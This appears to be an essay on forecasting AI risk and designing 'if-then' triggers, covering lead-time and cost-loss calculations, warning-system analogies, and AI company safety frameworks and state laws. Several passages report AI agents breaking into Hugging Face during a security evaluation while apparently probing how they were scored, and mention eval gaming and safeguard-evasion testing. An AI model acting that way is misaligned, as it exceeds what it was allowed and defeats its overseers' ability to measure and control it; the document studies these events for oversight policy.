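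Small choices in wording also affect such surveys. A post called *A major flaw* objected that one question offered only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, with no option for someone who expected none of them. Another problem was that the Forecasting Research Institute had framed a question around what other panelists would conclude. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, thanked it for revising its report after readers explained the error. The AGI question also depends on whether most panelists will agree, so a late date could mean slow progress or a long argument about whether AGI has arrived.

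### Views that no event before 2030 would test

One objection to this approach is that people's estimates of long-run risk rest on broad assumptions about how the world works. The skeptics in 2023 tended to think extinction was improbable because it would require a long chain of things to go wrong. Several concerned participants applied the same reasoning to survival, which they thought would require a long chain of things to go right. Both sides can explain most news from the next few years without giving up their assumptions.

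The results largely support this objection. Even the best question would settle only 5 percent of the typical pair's disagreement. Several questions together might do better, but five questions that each settled 5 percent of the remaining disagreement would still leave more than three quarters of the original. In practice, they would probably settle even less, because their answers overlap.

Still, the two groups disagree partly about timing, and events can test their predictions. They gave similar chances that within a thousand years AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being. Skeptics put the chance at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. But the median skeptic expected that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in the year 2450, while the median concerned participant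 expected this in 2045.

The institute lists as unanswered why the skeptics expected AI to master nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 but humans to remain in charge for another 350 years. Some skeptics mentioned robotics, slow adoption and resistance from society. A good near-term question might therefore be how quickly people hand over control after AI becomes better at a job. If companies or armies let AI make most of their important decisions within two years of it becoming able to, 2450 would look much too late.

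Another reply is to compare people's reasoning as well as their forecasts. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using another person's breakdown of the problem and filling in one's own probabilities. A skeptic might find that he and a worried colleague disagree only about the chance that AI systems will develop dangerous goals. The two could then stop arguing about computing power and look for evidence about goals, though this alone would not settle the dispute.

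Commenters on the institute's post questioned whether the groups have different worldviews. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, while someone who predicts continuity can cite the historical record. On this account, the concerned group relies on theory because of the position it is defending. Asking the same people about a subject on which the roles are reversed would help show whether this is right.

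### Doubts about conditional forecasts

Even people with good forecasting records on ordinary questions may be poor at conditional ones. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of little evidence about how accurate conditional forecasts are, and their results give reasons for concern. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. When concerned participants had ten minutes, their median estimate of an existential catastrophe given these disasters was 37 percent. In the one-hour version it was 17 percent, which was below the group's original estimate, perhaps because some people thought the disasters would provoke a strong response. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

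Some participants also misjudged how they would react. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates of risk, but some lowered their estimates during the study because governments had begun to pay attention.

Checking answers against the identity can reveal some errors, though coherent answers can still be badly wrong. If the skeptic in the invented case gave Q a 10 percent chance instead of 1 percent and kept his other numbers, the catastrophes that follow Q would have a probability of 0.2 percent, twice his total for all catastrophes. Rosenberg and colleagues found 13 incoherent answers, about 2 percent of the total, and dropped them.

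Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, but researchers can test whether people change their minds as they said they would. They could record the conditional forecasts now and ask the same people for their long-run forecast again once the answer to the near-term question is known. If most ignored an event that they had said would triple their estimate, planners would know not to rely on such statements. Until then, the results are more useful for choosing which questions to watch than for predicting how much anyone will update. Even the rankings are uncertain, because with only 22 participants many questions were not reliably better than others.

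### When people reinterpret the answer

A person can also accept that an event happened but deny that it was the event they had in mind. One skeptic said in advance that a positive METR finding might not worry him, because the models might only barely have the abilities and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous will imagine a more alarming version of the same finding.

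People can disagree in good faith about what an outcome shows, since a yes-or-no question covers a wide range of events. For example, a worried observer can treat the Hugging Face attack as the power-seeking that the 2023 question described, while a skeptic can point out that the agents were in a hacking evaluation and that OpenAI contained them. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them, which gives some support to both readings.

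More precise questions would help. For example, forecasters could give separate estimates for an attack during a test, an attack during ordinary use, and an attack that the developer failed to stop for a week. Rosenberg and colleagues also planned to have a panel, with each side suggesting half the members, settle ambiguities in a question about US regulation. A panel that both sides accept makes it harder to deny that an event occurred, but each person still has to decide what the event implies about risk by 2100.

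People may not need to agree about the risk from AI by 2100 to agree on a plan. One participant in the 2023 study argued that policies should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity is 1 percent or 25 percent, because both are far too high. People who accept this argument can leave the probability unsettled and debate which observations should lead to which measures.

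## Triggers and how they are set

People who agree on which observations should lead to which measures can write that agreement down as a trigger, in enough detail that nobody has to renegotiate it when one of those observations occurs.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a government fears that AI systems with a time horizon of 160 hours (four working weeks) could shut down the power grid with little human help. Electricity companies would need 12 months to replace their most vulnerable control software. Both figures are invented. A complete trigger for this danger has seven parts.

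| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Observable | The 50 percent time horizon of the best public model |
| Threshold | 20 hours |
| Confirmation rule | A second evaluator, using different tasks, also gets more than 20 hours within a month |
| Decision-maker | The energy minister, or a named deputy |
| Action | Order the companies to replace the software |
| Deadline | The minister signs within a month of confirmation, and the companies finish 12 months later |
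| Condition for standing down | Evaluators trace the readings to an error in the tests, or the new software is in place and has survived a trial attack |

Real warning systems often lack one of these parts. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer who studies them, gives two examples in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004). She criticizes the US Department of Homeland Security's color-coded terrorism alerts, which had thresholds but no actions, because it was unclear what an alert meant or what anyone should do about it. Her other example is the Firestone tires on Ford Explorers, which blew out at a surprisingly high rate. State Farm Insurance detected the first signs in 1998, but Ford reacted only after 500 injuries and roughly 150 deaths. She attributes part of the delay to a split warranty, under which Ford was responsible for the car and Firestone for the tires. Responsibility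 for AI is split in a similar way when one company trains a model and another builds a product on it, so a trigger should name one decision-maker.

A trigger should also direct action at the right people. In Insurance Journal's *Hazard Warnings* (2016), the hazard researcher Tom Cova complains that his colleagues tend to study only one or two of three questions: whom to warn, what to tell them to do, and when. A well-timed warning to AI companies would not protect the grid if only the electricity companies can replace the software.

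People who set triggers tend to forget to say when the measure should end. A town that evacuates when a river reaches six meters can let people return when it falls to five. The gap keeps people from being sent back and forth if the river hovers around six meters. A published AI model doesn't lose its abilities, so the condition for ending a measure usually has to be that the reading was mistaken or that a defense now works. Without such a condition, the people who pay for the measure have to assume they will pay indefinitely, and they will resist the trigger more.

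### One reading, three uses

A reading of 20 hours could appear in a plan in any of these forms:

- As a threshold: "Above 20 hours, we consider the grid to be at elevated risk."
- As a reassessment trigger: "If the time horizon passes 20 hours, the minister must meet the electricity companies within two weeks and publish a decision on whether to change the plan."
- As an action trigger: "If two evaluators find a time horizon above 20 hours, the minister must order the companies to replace the software within a month."

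The threshold only classifies the situation. The reassessment trigger does little harm if the reading is wrong, but the minister can hold the meeting and change nothing. Only the action trigger ensures that the work starts, but a false reading could waste a great deal of money.

A plan can use more than one form of trigger. In New Zealand guidance on climate adaptation, Deep South Challenge's *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021), planners review their objectives at an early "signal" (a reassessment trigger) and take the next action at a later "trigger" (an action trigger).

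In AI, the best-known action triggers are "if-then commitments." Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a specified dangerous capability, its developer must have specified protections in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model until they are ready. Several AI companies have adopted policies of this kind.

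### How far ahead to set the trigger

If the minister waits for a time horizon of 160 hours, the grid will be exposed for the whole year that the companies need to protect it. The trigger must come before the danger by at least the time needed to respond. For an indicator that doubles at a steady rate, this gives:

> trigger level = danger level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

With a doubling time of four months, a 12-month response takes up three doublings. Halving 160 three times gives 20 hours.

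| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 49 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 20 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 9 hours |

All three rates have some support. The 89-day figure is METR's estimate from January 2026 for models released since 2024. If the minister chooses 49 hours and the horizon then doubles every four months, the companies will get less than seven months instead of 12. If she chooses 9 hours and the horizon doubles every seven months, they will have about 29 months and finish 17 months early. Finishing early wastes some money, and the software may be out of date by the time the danger arrives, but finishing late could lead to a blackout.

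The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If automating AI research speeds up progress after the trigger fires, the trigger will leave too little time even if the past rate was estimated correctly.

In 2026, METR's tasks could measure reliably only up to 16 hours, so they could not reliably show whether a model had reached a 20-hour trigger. METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview showed that the model had passed 9 hours, but not whether it had passed 20.

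The 12 months also leave out some delays. The second evaluator and the minister may each take a month. If evaluators test the leading models every two months, the horizon could pass the threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Together these delays add four months, so the response takes 16 months, or four doublings, and the trigger should be set at 10 hours. METR could measure a 10-hour horizon reliably, but Mythos Preview had already passed it by May 2026. A government that discovered this danger then would have needed to shorten its response, because no trigger could have given it 16 months.

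### Triggers for rising seas

Planners find it hard to set triggers for sea-level rise, even though it is far slower than AI progress. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, worked through the problem for six coastal sites in New Zealand. Their danger level was the point at which a storm tide that now has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year would occur five times in ten years. A town that waited for those floods would adapt too late, so the study used smaller, more frequent floods as warnings.

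| | Five storm tides in ten years, of a size that now has this chance each year | Median start of the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 18% | 2030 |
| Trigger | 5% | 2043 |
| Danger level | 1% | 2054 |

The median dates put the trigger 11 years before the danger, but the uncertainty around each date is so wide that Stephens and colleagues had only 50 percent confidence that the trigger would come first, compared with 80 percent for the signal. They concluded that it is difficult to choose a level that will almost certainly be reached before the danger, but not several decades before. They recommended adding social and economic signs, such as insurers withdrawing cover.

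The New Zealand settings also worked badly in some other places. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, where tides matter more than storms, the danger level would be reached too soon after the earlier levels for them to give useful warning. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, where storm surges dominate, it would probably not be reached before 2200. Thresholds for AI are unlikely to transfer any better from one risk to another. A time horizon that gives a year's notice of attacks on the grid might give no notice of AI that can help someone make a biological weapon.

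### When a warning justifies action

Lead time determines when action would have to start, but not whether the danger is likely enough to justify it. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avert, and p the probability of the harm if nobody acts. Acting costs C whether or not the harm was coming. Not acting costs L with probability p, so on average it costs p × L. Acting is therefore better when p × L is greater than C:

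> act if p > C / L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a response costs $60. If a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false, even if he judges the odds perfectly.

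In the grid example, suppose the new software costs $2 billion, an attack would cost $40 billion, and the software would prevent half of that damage. L is then $20 billion, so the government should act if the chance of an attack is above 10 percent. If it wrongly assumed the software would prevent all of the damage, it would act above 5 percent.

A government that starts with a 2 percent chance of an attack (odds of 1 to 49) must reach 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) to justify the order. A reading strong enough to do this must have a likelihood ratio of at least 49/9, or about 5.4.

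Under this rule, people who disagree about a risk can still agree on a measure. If C/L is 0.05 percent, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent should both want to act. If C/L is 5 percent, they will disagree about whether to act, and only evidence about the risk itself could resolve the disagreement.

The rule needs two qualifications for AI. First, it compares acting now with never acting, but a decision-maker who still has time for another test may do better by waiting. The lead-time calculation gives the last date on which waiting is possible. Second, L should exclude damage that people would prevent anyway. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the example of fraud. Early cases might lead banks to improve their defenses before the losses became very large, so there is less to gain from preparing in advance.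 He reserves if-then commitments for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing over $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing over $10 billion.

### Noisy readings and confirmation

Measurement errors can reduce the lead time a trigger gives. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a reading that is wrong by a factor of two sets off the trigger four months too early or too late. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 5 to 40 hours, so a government with a 20-hour trigger could not have told whether the model was eight months short of it or four months past it.

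Requiring confirmation reduces false alarms, but it also means that some real dangers are missed or detected later. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a system that estimates every hour whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the system raised an alarm at every estimate above 50 percent, its false-alarm ratio was 21.4 percent. Requiring several such estimates within a set period cut that ratio to 3.2 percent, but also cut the share of sepsis cases caught from 93 to 88 percent.

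Hourly estimates make confirmation fairly quick. If a government waited four months for the next time-horizon test, the time horizon would double in the meantime. Repeating the same test also does little to correct errors in the test itself, such as badly timed tasks, so the grid trigger requires a second evaluator with different tasks.

The cost and loss rule suggests accepting many false alarms when a missed warning would be very harmful. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* similarly recommends sending alerts at a predicted level of shaking well below the level that causes damage, because otherwise missed alerts are the most common outcome.

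*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on past volcanic eruptions. For Whakaari in New Zealand, it assumed that a false alarm cost $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions cost $20 million. Acting on the forecasts would have cut total costs by more than 30 percent. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the forecasts would have cut losses by about 90 percent despite 40 false alarms.

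The Ontake result covers only one eruption and assumes that officials would still act after dozens of false alarms. It also shows why a forecast needs checking before it goes into the rule. The alarm threshold was a forecast value of 0.8, but only about one alarm in 40 came before an eruption, so 0.8 did not mean an 80 percent chance of an eruption. Volcanologists can discover this from past records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check a forecast against.

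### When people stop responding

False alarms may also make people less likely to respond to the next warning. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that tornadoes kill and injure more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings are false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raises expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent, with other factors held constant. Lead time has an effect of about the same size, so issuing more doubtful warnings to gain time might not save any lives.

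Roulston and Smith modelled how this changes the best threshold. The simplest version of their model assumes that every forecast probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally common, that acting costs almost nothing, and that the share of people who respond equals the threshold. If the service warns at a probability of 10 percent, only 10 percent of people respond.

| Warn above | Harm that comes after a warning | People who respond | Harm prevented |
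|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 58% | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

The best threshold in this version is 58 percent, even though the ordinary rule would recommend warning at almost any probability. That is close to the 60 percent the UK's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that little is known about how false alarms affect people's responses. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces expected costs by less than 5 percent. Both conditions would probably hold for warnings of an AI catastrophe, so the model gives only a weak reason to wait for near certainty.

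How people respond may also depend on how often they hear the alarm. *Warning Systems* (Paté-Cornell and Benito-Claudio, 1987) uses different models for fires in student dormitories and accidents at nuclear power plants. Students judge a dormitory alarm by its past performance. Nuclear accidents are too rare for that, so people rely on how dangerous they already believe nuclear power to be. A large AI emergency would resemble the nuclear case, but if a reassessment trigger fired every month, officials would come to judge it by its past performance, as students do a dormitory alarm.

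According to Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, after a single false alarm people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the false alarm happened. Repeated false alarms are more damaging, though people tolerate them better when officials explain them. An AI evaluator that withdraws a reading should therefore publish the reason.

### Reasons to commit in advance

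It is easier to agree on a fair threshold before anyone knows whom it will hurt. When a trigger fires, the people who have to act will often have an interest in doubting it. For example, a company may have a product ready for release, or a minister may face an election.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI companies act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. Its author imagines a 2020 commitment to pause if AI showed what looked like deception, and argues that AI has since done so. Standards may have slipped as the threshold approached, or a trigger written in 2020 may have been a poor one, because people knew less then about which kinds of deception are dangerous. An imaginary commitment cannot settle this, but a real one that included the reasons for it would let people check whether those reasons still held.

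Advance commitment also helps other people plan. Electricity companies that know about the 20-hour trigger can arrange for engineers before it is reached. Karnofsky makes a similar point about AI developers, who can estimate when their models will reach a trigger and hire security staff in time. He also thinks a commitment can appeal to people with very different expectations. People who think the danger is close get protection soon, and those who think it is distant or will never come can accept the commitment because they expect it to require little more than testing.

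### Objections and replies

One objection is that planners may commit to the wrong variable. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a student, Paul Fischbeck, estimated that failures of the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles would destroy about one flight in 1,000. They relied partly on evidence that technicians had bonded some tiles poorly. NASA thought the estimate was too high and asked a contractor to redo the analysis. The contractor instead counted tiles lost in flight, only one in 68 flights, and the estimated risk fell to one in 3,000. After the shuttle lost two more tiles, the estimate returned to about one in 1,000.

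A trigger tied to lost tiles would not have fired even when technicians could already have found the weakness. Paté-Cornell is defending her own study, but her reasoning is sound, because three lost tiles are too few to estimate the risk. Even her study did not closely examine the reinforced panels on the edge of the wing, where debris seems to have first struck the shuttle Columbia before its destruction in 2003. Planners can reduce this problem by using more than one observable and setting a date to review the choice. They should also let the decision-maker act before the trigger fires, since the commitment only needs to prevent late action.

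Another objection is that people will game the trigger. A developer has little reason to get its model's best performance on a test if passing would mean delaying a product. Karnofsky notes that a model may seem to lack a capability until testers change the prompt, train it further or give it better tools. He wants experienced people to try hard to draw out the model's abilities. Using people who don't work for the developer would be safer.

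He also proposes "limit evals," the hardest relevant tests that are practical to run. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test is hard to game, accidentally or deliberately, but it is slow and expensive. Evaluators can start with cheaper tests of skills that the task requires, and run the limit eval only if the model passes them.

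The charge of false precision is partly right, because the 20-hour threshold could have been 9 or 49 hours with a different doubling time. But if the plan says only that the minister will act "when AI becomes dangerous," somebody will still have to choose a level later, probably under more pressure. It's better to publish the number with the calculation behind it, so that others can correct it when a new estimate of the doubling time comes out. If changes took effect only after, say, three months, it would be harder to raise the threshold just as a model approached it.

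*There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, another LessWrong post, raises a more serious objection, that if-then commitments mean racing "to the brink" and hoping to be able to stop there. Setting the trigger early answers this when people know what the response is and how long it takes, but for some dangers they don't. Karnofsky writes that it is unclear how or when developers will be able to reliably detect or prevent an AI system from seeking power against their wishes. If the response time is unknown, no one can be certain that a trigger level is early enough. In that case, the objection is a good argument for starting the research now and limiting development until the response time is known.

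### Several triggers of rising severity

A plan can have several triggers, arranged in order of severity, because the cost and loss rule justifies cheap measures at a lower probability than expensive ones. In the grid example, which uses invented figures, the loss averted at each step excludes what the cheaper steps would avert.

| Step | Cost | Loss averted | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the vulnerable software and test AI models monthly | $20 million | $2 billion | 1% |
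| Write and test the replacement | $300 million | $6 billion | 5% |
| Install it everywhere | $2 billion | $20 billion | 10% |

Responding in steps makes errors less costly. A false alarm at the first step wastes $20 million instead of $2 billion, and the monthly tests may show that the time horizon was the wrong thing to watch. Each step can also use a different observable, such as a time horizon for the first and a simulated attack on a grid for the last.

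More levels are not always better. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an experiment in which student pilots watched for other aircraft while doing a task like flying, found no benefit from three levels of alert over two. The result may not apply to governments, because pilots have seconds to respond while ministers have months. But officials might use the easier steps as a reason to put off the last and hardest one, so that step still needs its own decision-maker and deadline.

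The early steps are most valuable when they shorten the later ones. If writing the replacement software in advance cuts the remaining response from 12 months to eight, and the doubling time is four months, the trigger for installing the software can rise from 20 hours to 40. The minister could then wait four months longer before committing $2 billion, provided that evaluators had tasks long enough to measure 40 hours by then.

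## Triggers in company policy and law

AI companies wrote the first triggers for dangerous AI before any law required them to. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three contained if-then commitments of the kind Karnofsky described later in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared them and found that all three set conditions for halting both development and deployment if the developer's protections were inadequate.

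The idea spread quickly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to assess their models' risks, including, where appropriate, "before and during training," according to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025). *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recounts that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science* in 2024.

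Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the protections each one required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's wording, which was softer than people tend to remember: the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's scaling got ahead of its safety procedures.

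OpenAI's first framework scored each model before and after protections were applied. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post written when the framework came out, notes that OpenAI planned to run its tests at least every time the effective compute used in training doubled. The post praises the framework, then mostly retracts the praise and expresses hope that OpenAI will lower its thresholds.

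### What each framework requires

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit triggers. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. In each category, a model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented one. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

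OpenAI first assesses a model with automated tests whose pass marks are set in advance. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's top leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

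OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement shows how hard it is to design a trigger that leaves time to respond. One way to reach this level is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means four, AI would make 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the trigger was met. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator. It also gives an earlier indicator, a superhuman AI research scientist, but no test for it.

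Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the capability levels that worry it, which is a sensible way to gain time. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, an alert must lead to a response plan that "appropriate" governance bodies review and approve. The policy names three bodies as examples, so an alert triggers a reassessment with no single decision-maker.

| | What the company measures | Who decides | What must follow |
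|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Capabilities and overall risk, in regular risk reports | Company leadership, with outside review of some reports | Publication, and progress on a public safety roadmap |
| OpenAI (2025) | High and Critical levels in three areas | Company leadership, advised by its safety group | Safeguards before release at High, and a halt at Critical until standards exist |
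| Google DeepMind (2025) | Alert thresholds below critical capability levels | Internal safety and governance councils | An approved response plan |

In all three cases, the company that trains the model also decides whether it has reached the threshold. The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

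### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and removed the pledge to pause, so its entry in the table would have looked different a year earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and risk reports, with rules for outside reviewers. The risk reports come out every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026).

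Anthropic still pledges to pause, but no longer if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). It may seldom have such a lead. The AI Futures Project put the lead among the top American developers at zero to two months in 2025, and if no developer is clearly ahead, a pledge with this condition would not require any of them to pause.

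Anthropic gave competition as one reason. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member defended flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast." Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also said the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

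The argument from competition has some merit. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, another company, perhaps a less careful one, would build the dangerous model anyway. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. What had changed was that the thresholds were closer and governments had done less than it hoped. Advance commitments are meant for times when keeping them is hard, so that difficulty is a weak reason for giving one up.

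Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every such promise by an AI company worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. This wider effect on AI companies' commitments may matter more than the pause, which Anthropic never had to carry out.

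The new policy does give outsiders more to examine, including the Anthropic risk reports that METR reviewed. In its reviews, METR said the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. However, if time horizons double every four months, they nearly triple during a six-month gap between reports. The policy itself changes more often than that, and Anthropic lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 as all taking effect within about three months of 3.0.

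### Compute, revenue and incidents in the law

Legislators have had to choose triggers that a court can apply, and "dangerous capability" is hard to prove. The European Union, California and New York rely instead on training compute, company revenue and definitions of serious incidents. (Illinois lawmakers have taken up the subject in a bill of their own, SB 315.)

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
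|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue | No threshold | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million for the main duties |
| Incidents to report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | Death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer | Similar to California's |
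| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

Compute is the only one of these measures that gives lead time, because developers know before a training run how much they will use. The EU uses this lead time by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed its compute threshold. But compute thresholds become less reliable as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, a dangerous capability that first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations will need only 10²⁶ a year later.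 After that, a model with the same capability can fall outside California's definition.

A revenue threshold reasonably spares small companies the paperwork and puts the heaviest duties on those that can afford them. But revenue doesn't measure danger, and the threshold depends on past revenue. California uses the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not face the main duties until 2028.

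An incident definition applies only after something has gone wrong, and its wording can decide whether an event is reportable. In July 2026, in the best-known AI incident of the year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this was a reportable incident under California law. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and none has been reported from the break-in. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

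California sued OpenAI anyway in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

None of the three laws requires a developer to stop training when it crosses the compute or revenue threshold, though the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. The main duties are to assess risks, publish a safety framework and report incidents. GovAI points out that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws, and California can penalize a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. This gives company triggers some legal force, but companies still write them and can remove them. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, which California could otherwise have held it to.

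OpenAI keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers released models, but covers internally used models only when the risk is that they get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for this document and said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. The halt at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework.

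### Precautionary ratings

Companies activated their first triggers because they were uncertain about their models' capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that operates a computer for its user, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI had described its preparations for that level the month before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

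Acting on "cannot rule out" lowers the threshold in practice, which makes sense when the protections are a small burden compared with the harm. The companies released all three models on schedule or close to it. These cases show that developers will follow a trigger when it requires some engineering work and some refused requests, which is an easier test than having to give up a product.

### The first Critical rating

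OpenAI's Critical trigger was potentially much more burdensome. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first Critical one the company had given. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

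OpenAI seems to have rated Astra honestly, even though it had room to avoid the rating. The definition requires a model to defeat "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI could have argued that its examples, a hardened browser and an operating system, were too few. It also noticed that Astra's perfect score on one public benchmark might reflect contamination, so it checked with a test built from 20 more recent flaws.

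OpenAI's next steps fit the written rule less well. The framework requires a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on August 18. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. It then judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI wrote the standard for ending the halt after the halt had begun, and it also judged whether it had met that standard. One can still read this as the rule working as intended, since a halt should end when protections are ready.

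A year earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 version, had welcomed the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that it set no level of assurance for safeguards and so was not much of a commitment. OpenAI reported that when it tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and other layers of protection back up the model's refusals. But OpenAI published no pass mark, so nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5 percent was enough to pass.

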